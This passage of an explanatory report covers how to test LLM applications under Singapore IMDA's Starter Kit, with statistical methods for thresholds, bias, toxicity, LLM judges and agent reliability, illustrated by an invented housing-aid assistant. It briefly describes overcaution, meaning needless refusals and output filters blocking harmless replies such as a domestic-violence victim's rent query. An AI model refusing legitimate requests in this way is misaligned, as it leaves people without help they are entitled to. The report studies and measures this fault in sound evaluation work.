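All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the test prompts resemble what real users will type. Three hundred rewordings of one question about rent arrears are not 300 independent tests. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because nobody knows exactly what users will type before release. Litmus prompts are deliberately provocative, so an application that scores 95% on them will probably fail on far fewer than 5% of residents' ordinary questions. The risk from a determined attacker is higher, because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one unsafe reply.

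Fixing the product and retesting it on the same prompts until none fail is the right way to remove known faults. But once the team has used those prompts to guide its fixes, they are no longer a fresh sample and the rule of three does not apply. IMDA accepts that passing a hard gate shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases, and that the product may still fail on unusual ones. To estimate how often it still fails, the city would need prompts that the developers had never seen.

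### Who sets the marks, and who can move them

IMDA says a product has achieved "baseline safety and reliability" when it meets the thresholds set by its own organisation. One city might require its assistant to state the income limit correctly 99% of the time and another only 90%, yet both could say they had achieved the baseline. Residents couldn't tell from this how reliable either assistant was unless the cities also published their thresholds.

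Under the kit, tolerable error depends on the use, and the law and the hard gates limit an organisation's freedom to set its own pass mark. This is a good argument against having one number for every product, but a weaker one against common thresholds for products of the same kind, such as chatbots that explain welfare benefits. IMDA seems to recognise this, since it wants results to become more comparable and hopes for public rankings of applications.

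Later publications have not filled the gap. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* adapted the procedure for an international network of evaluators. It keeps both kinds of threshold, notes the lack of a universal standard, and lists the difficulty of comparing results as an open problem. A company can't take a threshold from ISO/IEC 42001 either. IMDA aligned the kit with this international standard for managing AI, which sets requirements for procedures and governance. But as MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) points out, the standard doesn't specify the metrics that would show that a model's risks are acceptable.

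Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds partly on the kit. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as a common method for benchmarking and red teaming. A common method would make two products' scores easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which scores are good enough.

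IMDA says teams must set their thresholds before testing, so that they can't choose them to suit the results. An organisation can still change a threshold after seeing the results, but it needs evidence and a written record. The threshold should rise if the failures turn out worse than expected, and it may fall if the team has added a safeguard later in the process, such as a human check.

This is reasonable, because a team learns things from a test that it couldn't have known beforehand. But the people who write the justification may also want to release the product, and they can cite almost any safeguard as a reason. Suppose the housing-aid assistant scores 93% against a threshold of 95%, and the team lowers the threshold because caseworkers review every recommendation. The caseworkers were always going to do that, so the team has learned nothing new and the threshold should stay at 95%.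 The city could guard against this by listing in advance which new safeguards would justify a lower threshold, and by having someone outside the team approve the change.

The kit was also incomplete when it came out. IMDA lists ten "core benchmarks" that teams can use instead of writing their own tests, and six were still in development. Those six included all three tests of factual knowledge, which cover general facts about Singapore, Singapore law, and general facts about Southeast Asia. Bias and data leakage have no core benchmark because IMDA considers them too dependent on the particular product.

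For undesirable content in Singapore, the kit names two existing public benchmarks as substitutes, and for everything else it explains how to build a test. The lack of ready-made tests may matter less than it appears, because most companies would have little use for a benchmark of general facts about Singapore. The housing-aid assistant, for example, needs questions about one city's rules, which only the city can write. Still, a small company hoping to avoid designing tests would have been disappointed.

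IMDA promised to release the three Singapore benchmarks by 2026 and the two for Southeast Asia gradually from that year, all through Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the Moonshot instructions for running the Starter Kit's tests, describes the recommended tests as an evolving list that the foundation is adding to over time. No one seems to have announced that the five benchmarks are finished.

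### What the pilot found

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot with its parent from February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that had LLM products with 16 specialist testing firms. Each product had to be in use or intended for use, and its tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model. Twelve of the products were for staff and five were for the public.

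Deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers ended up with a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or even hundreds of thousands. Even with no failures, a few hundred cases can't show that the true failure rate is much below 1%.

The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks were rarely useful except for checking that public-facing products did not produce harmful content. For example, Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspected scams on WhatsApp. Advai began with public collections of attacks, then added 386 prompts of its own, including doctored content and messages in the style of real scams. IMDA reports that these tailored tests were essential for uncovering weaknesses specific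 to CheckMate.

Grading was less of an obstacle, at least in that testers found ways to do it. Fourteen used LLM judges, language models that grade the product's outputs. Human reviewers took part in 13 cases, often to check the automated grades. AI Verify Foundation concluded that relying on people alone won't scale, but that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing needs.

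Changi General Hospital's product shows what the experts contribute. It summarises medical reports and recommends how closely to monitor each patient. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a summary that includes nine facts out of ten scores well. If the missing fact is the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report, the summary may be useless, and recognising that takes a doctor. The testing firm, SoftServe, also added two checks inside the product. One compared the facts the model extracted with an expert-approved list. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see whether they led to the right recommendation. Both used ordinary code, which reduced the hospital's reliance on an LLM judge and made it easier to find where an error started.

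The pilot has continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 further tests for 2026, including tests of a clinical guidance chatbot for doctors and a chatbot for children.

The pilot's organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results, which seriously limits the pilot as evidence for the kit. They wanted to learn how companies decide what to test and what gets in the way, and companies may have been more willing to take part if nobody was going to see their scores. The pilot is good evidence that outside testers can test a finished product within a few weeks, and that test data will be a problem. But it can't show how many of the 17 products would have passed a threshold set in advance, or whether the testing made any of them safer. Measuring the effect on safety would require a comparison with similar products that hadn't been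 tested this way, and the pilot included none.

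## Testing for factual errors, bias and toxic content

A threshold is useful only if the team has a sound way to produce the score. The Starter Kit describes tests for each of five risks, three of which bear directly on the housing-aid assistant: factual errors, bias in decisions and undesirable content. The assistant's test results below are invented.

### Factual errors

The most direct test compares the assistant's replies with answers the team wrote in advance. If the team writes 200 questions about rent support and 184 of the replies match, accuracy is 92%. The hard part is deciding what counts as a match. IMDA describes three approaches: checking for identical text, counting the words the two texts share, or using a model to compare their meaning.

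Counting the words a reply shares with the expected answer can rank a wrong reply above a correct one. Suppose the expected answer is "A household of three may earn up to $52,000 a year". The same sentence with the outdated limit of $48,000 shares ten of its eleven words and scores 0.91 on F1, which here balances the share of each text's words that appear in the other. "The limit for three people is $52,000 annually" is correct but shares only two words and scores 0.21. Searching for "$52,000" would grade both replies correctly, and a simple check like this is often the best one for amounts and deadlines.

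IMDA suggests splitting longer replies into separate claims. For example, if a resident asks how to apply for rent support, the assistant's reply might contain eight claims.

| Claim in the reply | True? | In the retrieved passages? |
|---|---|---|
| You can apply online | Yes | Yes |
| You can apply at any district office | Yes | Yes |
| A household of three may earn up to $52,000 | Yes | Yes |
| You need your lease | Yes | Yes |
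| You need two payslips | Yes | Yes |
| You need photo identification | Yes | Yes |
| The office replies within 21 days | Yes | Yes |
| You have 30 days to appeal against a refusal | Yes | No |

Groundedness is the share of a reply's claims that are supported. If a reply makes eight claims and seven are supported, its groundedness is 7/8 = 0.875. Precision is the share of claims that are true, so if all eight are true, precision is 8/8 = 1. Completeness is the share of the expected answer's claims that the reply includes. If the expected answer has ten claims and the reply includes eight of them, completeness is 0.8.

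If the reply had instead given the old leaflet's limit of $48,000, groundedness would still be 0.875, but precision would drop to the same value. Because different faults can produce equal scores, the team also needs to see which claims failed.

IMDA's formula for completeness divides the number of accurate claims in the reply by the number of claims in the expected answer, so a reply with many true but irrelevant claims could score above 1. The formula should instead count only the accurate claims that appear in the expected answer.

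The testing firm Resaro used the claim-by-claim approach on FinMate, a product that summarises money-laundering alerts for bank investigators. According to IMDA, Resaro's 400 test samples included 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as missing values. A language model extracted the facts from each summary, and Resaro compared amounts, dates and names with verified data.

Someone has to supply the verified answers, and IMDA points to tools that save a lot of work by generating questions and expected answers from a product's own documents. But if the old leaflet is still in the city's document store, the tool could produce $48,000 as the expected answer, and the test would mark the outdated reply as correct. For information that changes, the expected answers should come from the council's current rules.

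The assistant should also decline questions outside its job. If the team writes 40 such questions and the assistant declines 36, its refusal rate is 90%. The most useful questions are close to the boundary, such as a request to withdraw a neighbour's application. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the product still tries to answer. If the team removed every passage about appeals and the assistant still gave the 30-day deadline, they would know the figure came from the model's training.

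Component tests of retrieval use similar measures. Suppose a question needs three passages from the store, and the retrieval step returns five, including two of those three. Its recall, the share of needed passages that it returned, is 2/3, and its precision, the share of returned passages that were needed, is 2/5. IMDA advises teams to prioritize recall, since models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages.

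Recall could help the team act on the groundedness score of 0.5 in the earlier example. If retrieval found the right passages for 20 of the 25 unsupported answers, changing the search settings is unlikely to help much, and the team should look at the system prompt or the model instead.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool that also checks whether the reply answers the question. A model reads the reply, writes the question it seems to answer, and compares this with what the user asked. A reply about appeal deadlines could be true and fully grounded but useless to someone who asked about payslips.

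### A tenancy study that goes beyond accuracy

In the rent-support reply, the only unsupported claim is a legal deadline. A groundedness score gives it the same weight as any other claim, but a resident given a wrong deadline could lose the right to appeal. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers questions about tenancy law and counted any unsupported deadline as a serious failure, however good the rest of the reply was.

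One team wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. They used 1,400 for development, 300 for validation and 300 for the final test. They kept questions about the same legal issue in the same set so that the final test did not contain close copies of questions the developers had seen. They froze the system before looking at the test questions. Two legal experts graded the replies independently, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

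The experts assessed whether the law was right, whether the evidence supported the claims, and whether the system should have answered at all. Sometimes the right response was to ask for a missing fact, decline, or refer the person to someone who could help. The paper also lists seven kinds of hard failure, which include fabricated citations, law from the wrong jurisdiction and unsupported deadlines or amounts. The score for one reply is

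τ = (1 − *h*) × *z*(law) × *z*(evidence) × *z*(decision)

Each *z* is 1 if the reply meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is 1 if there is any hard failure. A single fault therefore reduces the score to 0. The score excludes requirements that don't apply, so a system that rightly declines to answer doesn't lose marks for failing to state the law. The assistant's reply with seven supported claims out of eight scores 0.

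The study compared five versions of the system, all using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each version kept the earlier safeguards and added another.

| Version | Accurate | Trustworthy | Hard failures | Claims supported | Right kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly from retrieved text | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Also checks that sources apply to the case | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 77.8% | 68.7% |
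| Also builds the answer from selected evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| Also checks claims against the evidence | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 91.2% | 69.0% |
| Also decides whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |

Accuracy barely changed between the first and last versions, and the difference could easily be chance. But hard failures fell from 62 of the 300 replies to 17, a drop far too large to be chance. A team that looked only at accuracy would have seen little reason to build any of the safeguards. The evidence checks did almost nothing to help the system recognise when it shouldn't answer. Its score on this stayed near 69% until the last version, which had a separate step for that decision.

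Some of the gain was to be expected, because the safeguards check for much the same things that the trustworthiness score counts. The finding is still useful because the safeguards worked on questions the developers hadn't seen, but the study did not measure whether renters made better decisions. Because each version kept all the earlier safeguards, the results also don't show what any one of them would do alone.

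The paper also doesn't explain why 234 of the fourth version's replies counted as trustworthy when only 207 were the right kind of response. At least 27 replies must have passed despite being the wrong kind, such as an answer where the experts expected a request for more information. The graders may have accepted near misses, such as a referral instead of a refusal.

The results for individual topics are less certain. The final version's hard failure rate was highest, at 9.1%, for questions on access, privacy and protection. If the test set had the same mix of topics as the full benchmark, that rate represents four out of 44 replies.

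The study's approach suits the housing-aid assistant well because both deal with rules, deadlines and people who may lose their homes. But even the best version had a hard failure rate of 5.7%. At 2,000 questions a week, that would mean about 113 serious failures.

### Bias in the fast-track recommendations

Parity testing compares results across different groups of people. Suppose the assistant processes 200 applications from each of two groups and recommends fast-track review for 60 in the first group (30%) and 45 in the second (22.5%). The second rate is 0.75 times the first. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate bias and warrants further investigation.

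The gap between the rates is 7.5 percentage points, but samples of this size are noisy. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 200) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 16 points. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

Neither result is conclusive. If both groups truly had a rate of about 26%, samples this small would still give a ratio below 0.8 nearly one time in five. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a gap of 16 points, so it doesn't show that the assistant is fair. The city would need about 540 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7.5 points.

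A real gap might also have a legitimate cause. For example, more people in one group may have eviction dates. To check, caseworkers could decide which applicants qualify for fast-track review under the city's rules, without seeing the assistant's recommendations.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 200 |
| Applicants who qualify | 64 | 48 |
| Qualify, and the assistant recommends them | 48 | 36 |
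| Don't qualify, but the assistant recommends them | 12 | 9 |
| Share of qualifying applicants it recommends | 75% | 75% |
| Share of its recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-qualifying applicants it recommends | 8.8% | 5.9% |

The assistant now looks fair on two measures. A qualifying applicant has the same 75% chance of a recommendation in either group, and recommendations are equally dependable for both groups. But it is more likely to recommend non-qualifying applicants in the first group. When different shares of two groups qualify, any system that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three measures. IMDA cites this result to explain why teams have to choose between them.

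For a hiring product whose recommendations a person reviews, IMDA favours the first measure, the share of qualifying people who get a recommendation. The same choice makes sense here because a caseworker can easily reject an applicant who shouldn't be on the fast track, but may not notice one whom the assistant left in the ordinary queue. However, the measure depends on the caseworkers' labels. If their judgements favour one group, the assistant can match them perfectly and be just as unfair.

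Perturbation testing needs no such labels. It compares files that differ only in a detail such as the name. Suppose the team takes 500 applications and replaces a name typical of one group with a name typical of another, and the recommendation changes in 15 cases (3%). The recommendation is worse with the second group's name in 12 of those cases and better in the other three.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the name, because a model can give different answers to identical files. The direction of the changes helps to separate the two explanations. If only random variation were at work, each change would be equally likely to favour either group, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is

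(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 ≈ 0.018

The numbers on top are the number of ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. Doubling the result to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way gives *p* ≈ 0.035. That is moderate evidence that the name matters, though it would be weaker if the team had tried several pairs of groups and reported only the most striking one.

The perturbation test finds evidence of bias, while the parity test is inconclusive. They can disagree because the parity test compares different people, whose incomes, arrears and family circumstances also differ, and that variation can hide a small effect. The perturbation test removes this variation by comparing versions of the same file. In this example, the second group loses a net nine recommendations in 500, or 1.8 percentage points, which the parity test would have little chance of detecting with 200 people in each group.

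A parity test could also pick up bias that swapping names would miss. For example, the assistant might mark down applicants from certain districts where one group mostly lives. IMDA recommends changing indirect clues like district as well as names, separately and in combination. It also recommends reading the assistant's reasons, since these can become stereotyped even when the recommendation stays the same.

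The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of test. IMDA reports that the testing firm Asenion gave a Taiwanese company's tool for scoring job interviews identical answers from candidates of different genders and races, then compared the groups' results using the four-fifths rule. Suppose the city applied the same rule to its 500 pairs, and the assistant recommended 150 applicants under the first set of names and 141 under the second. The ratio would be 0.94, well above the 0.8 needed to pass, even though the pattern of changes suggests that names affect the outcome.

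The city could have its input filter remove names before the file reaches the model, then repeat both tests. Filtering should eliminate the effect of the name, but not the effect of the applicant's district.

### Toxic content and needless refusals

A model that is nearly always polite may still produce an occasional insult, so tests for toxic language often run each prompt several times. A classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists two measures for summarising these scores. Both are familiar from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model into toxic language. Its tests used 25 samples for each prompt.

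Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the replies to each prompt, averaged across all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one reply that scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.81, expected maximum toxicity is 0.41 and toxicity probability is one in three.

Both measures depend on the number of samples, because each one is another chance for the model to produce something bad. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. Two teams could therefore report 0.1% and 2.5% for the same product. In 100,000 replies, about a year's use of the assistant, the city should expect around 100 toxic ones.

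The overall rate doesn't show how the failures are spread across prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred produces a toxic reply 10% of the time, and the others never do. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but the toxicity probability over 25 samples is now only about 0.9%. This second product scores better on toxicity probability and would probably be easier to fix, because the team could look for what the prompts that produce toxic replies have in common.

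The classifier also makes mistakes, and it may make more with some kinds of language than others. IMDA recommends local tests because people may refer to harmful things in slang that a general classifier doesn't recognise. Two such tests, RabakBench and SGHateCheck, cover Singlish (Singapore's everyday form of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. IMDA doesn't report how error rates differ between dialects, so the city would have to measure this itself.

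Suppose the assistant replies in whatever style the resident uses, and the team collects 1,000 harmless replies in standard English and 1,000 in a local dialect. If the classifier flags 20 of the standard English replies and 60 of the dialect replies, the assistant will look three times as toxic in the dialect, even though it isn't toxic in either. If the same classifier also filters the assistant's output, its errors will unfairly deprive people who use the dialect of three times as many good answers.

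Scores can also shift for reasons unrelated to the product. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku to grade toxicity instead of Perspective API, because Perspective API's owner could change it between tests. But Claude Haiku was also one of the four models under test, so it graded its own replies, and models may favour text from their own family.

A filter can remove toxic replies, but it will also block some harmless ones. Suppose the city's output filter catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. If 100 out of 100,000 replies are toxic, the filter would block 90 toxic replies and 999 harmless ones. Even with this low error rate, most of the replies it blocks would be harmless, because harmless replies are so much more common.

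Whether that is a good trade depends on what the blocked replies contain. A resident might write that her former partner has threatened to kill her and ask whether she can get emergency rent support. Both her message and a helpful reply would contain words about violence. A refusal could harm her much more than a rude remark would.

IMDA therefore tells teams to test helpfulness alongside safety. XSTest, a public benchmark, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to make one's wife explode with laughter, and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. A specialised product may rightly decline many of the safe prompts as off-topic, so the city should write its own safe prompts. If the assistant refused 6 of 200 legitimate questions about housing aid, its rate of needless refusals would be 3%, and the team should read all six refused questions and the assistant's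 replies.

Realistic test questions can be hard to invent. AIDX, a firm that tests AI products, tested a public health chatbot in Singapore with about 500 standard cases and 700 adversarial prompts. IMDA reports that artificial prompts alone were not enough, and that the tests had to reflect how people really behave.

### Checking and correcting an LLM judge

IMDA warns that LLM judges can be inconsistent and tend to prefer longer replies, and it wants human experts to check a sample of their decisions. Lucas and colleagues add that a judge comparing two replies may favour whichever comes first. They also note that if a judge runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives everything the judge grades, which matters if the city's test files contain real applications.

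To check a judge, people label a sample of replies as bad or acceptable without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then calculates the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it doesn't flag. The sample must include replies the judge didn't flag, because reviewing only flagged replies would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

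Simple agreement is a poor substitute for these two rates. Suppose 3.9% of the assistant's replies are bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It would agree with the human labels 96.3% of the time, but a useless judge that never flagged anything would agree 96.1% of the time. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% on 1,280 samples in ten languages. This result is encouraging, but its strength depends on how many of the samples were unsafe.

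Once the team knows the two rates, it can correct the judge's count. If *r* is the true rate of bad replies, the judge flags

observed rate = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

The first part is the bad replies it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of the assistant's replies, the corrected rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1,000 replies, about 39 are bad. The judge flags 31 of these along with 29 acceptable replies, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

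Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the human-labelled sample as well as in the test. The uncertainty from the labelled sample can be large. If the city's two rates come from 100 bad and 200 acceptable replies, and the judge grades 1,000 replies, their method gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 7%. Most of the width comes from the specificity estimate. With 2,000 acceptable replies instead of 200, the interval narrows to roughly 2% to 6%.

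So the corrected figure of 3.9% is less exact than it sounds. If the city had set a threshold of 5%, the smaller sample couldn't show whether the assistant had passed. The formula can also give impossible results, such as a corrected rate below zero if the judge flagged only 2% of replies. That would suggest that the judge's specificity was higher on the new replies than estimated from the sample, or that chance had played a part.

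Recent audits show that the errors can be large. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its judge and checked it against human labels on 855 pairs of replies. The agent had access to its memory for only one reply in each pair.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human labels | 83 (9.7%) | 177 (20.7%) |
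| Flagged by the judge | 114 (13.3%) | 287 (33.6%) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Judge's specificity | 95.5% | 83.5% |

The judge missed very little but raised many false alarms. It also counted 161 cases in which memory had made a reply unsafe, nearly double the 81 in the human labels.

The judge was much worse at recognising safe replies when the agent had used its memory (bottom row of the table). Suppose a team had measured the judge's error rates only on replies without memory and used them to correct the count for replies with memory. The formula would have given 32%, barely below the raw 33.6% and far above the 20.7% in the human labels. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new replies as on the labelled ones.

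*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem when two models are compared. The correction formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which measures the judge's quality. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing. A weak judge makes the correction unstable because dividing by a small number magnifies any error.

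Fiedler tested two judges on exam questions in mathematics and biology. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a quality of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's, which is too close to zero to rule out guessing. When Fiedler applied the same correction rates to both models, the corrected comparison in one case ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. In simulations with a weak judge whose quality differed enough between models, this shared correction did worse than the raw counts. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model and reporting it with the results.

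The assistant's judge has a quality of 0.77, which is fairly good, but the city should still label a new sample before using the judge to decide whether a new model from the vendor is better. The new model's replies may be longer or more formal, and the judge may grade them differently.

Attempts to provoke harmful replies are especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no consistent relation between individual judges' scores and human ratings in tests of this kind. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found that disagreement between judges was inconsistent across criteria and types of harm. If disagreement varies by category, a judge that does well on insults may do badly on dangerous advice, so the city would need to check it on both.

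Using several judges and taking the majority view can reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that the judges share. If all of them assume that a confident answer with a citation is correct, they will all approve the $48,000 limit from the old leaflet.

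## Reliability: proposals for measuring repeated success

An accuracy test usually asks each question once and reports the average. But an average of 90% can describe two very different products.

Suppose the housing-aid assistant handles ten kinds of request, and the city can choose between two versions. Version A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of request. Version B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, questions about joint tenancies. If eight residents make the same request, version A gets all eight right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Version B gets all eight right for every kind except joint tenancies, so its probability averaged over the ten kinds is 90%.

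| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The last row is an example of pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The similarly named pass@k measures the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. That suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the version that works, but it is less suitable for a resident, who usually doesn't know to ask again after getting a wrong answer.

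To estimate pass^k, a team runs each task *n* times, counts the successes, *c*, and calculates C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If the assistant succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) credits the metric to τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and warns that the formula assumes earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The city would therefore have to delete each test recommendation from the caseworkers' queue before the next run.

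Version B is easier to deploy safely because it fails only on questions about joint tenancies. The city can fix that fault or send those questions to a caseworker, and the assistant will then handle everything else correctly. Version A's failures are not confined to one kind of request, so the city cannot isolate them this way. They are also harder to detect before release. Testing each kind of request once would always expose version B's fault, but version A would pass all ten tests 35% of the time.

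This advantage disappears if nobody thinks to test joint tenancies. Every resident with a joint tenancy would then get a wrong answer, however often they asked. With version A, the city could at least run each request three times and take the majority answer, which would raise the success rate to about 97%.

Real systems fall between the two. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of them, so it is much closer to version B than its average alone shows. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, averaged 57.4%, nine points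 lower than Claude Opus 5, but succeeded in all 20 runs on only 17.6% of tasks, 30 points lower.

### Princeton's four dimensions

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what people mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), examines how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems. It identifies four dimensions of reliability and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

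| Dimension | Metric | How the score is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the mix of actions taken |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that would have to change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | Falls from 1 towards 0 as cost, time and other resources vary more between runs |
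| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
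| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average seriousness of the violations, where low is 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1 |

The robustness ratios cannot exceed 1. If rewording the questions cuts the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 68%, its prompt robustness is 0.85.

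The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate hard constraint because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts their measures but rejects any composite score, and calls for teams to set a minimum for each measure before the runs begin.

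Version B scores a perfect 1 on outcome consistency because each of its tasks either always succeeds or always fails. Version A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 if the team runs each task very many times. With only five runs per task, its expected score is 0.71, because a small sample can look more consistent than the system is. Even a task that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

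Consistency is useful only alongside accuracy, since an assistant that always gives residents the outdated $48,000 income limit would also score 1. On the group's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

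Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks they used from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

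They ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each instruction. They made tools fail at random 20% of the time, changed the format of data, and, after each agent had finished, asked it how confident it was. LLM judges checked the runs for rule violations, such as failing to verify a customer's identity.

The models became much more accurate over those two years, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but many still struggled when an instruction was reworded. Newer models stated confidence levels that better matched their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong.

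The final version of the study added newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All the new models were clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents, so it had no results for the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable.

That version also corrected two errors. The original formula for outcome consistency gave any task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes in five counted the same as two in five. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in an accessible file and on public websites, and the group blocked access to both. The overall trend remained after both corrections.

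How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. The dashboard's least accurate agent has a reliability score of 0.69, and its most accurate, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, has 0.85. The most accurate agent fails about three-quarters fewer tasks than the least accurate, and its reliability score is about half as far from perfect. Reliability has therefore improved more slowly than accuracy, though the rise from 0.69 to 0.85 understates the progress. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and every agent already scores at least 0.84 on it, so that third has little room to rise.

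In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also point out that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress need not be slow. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

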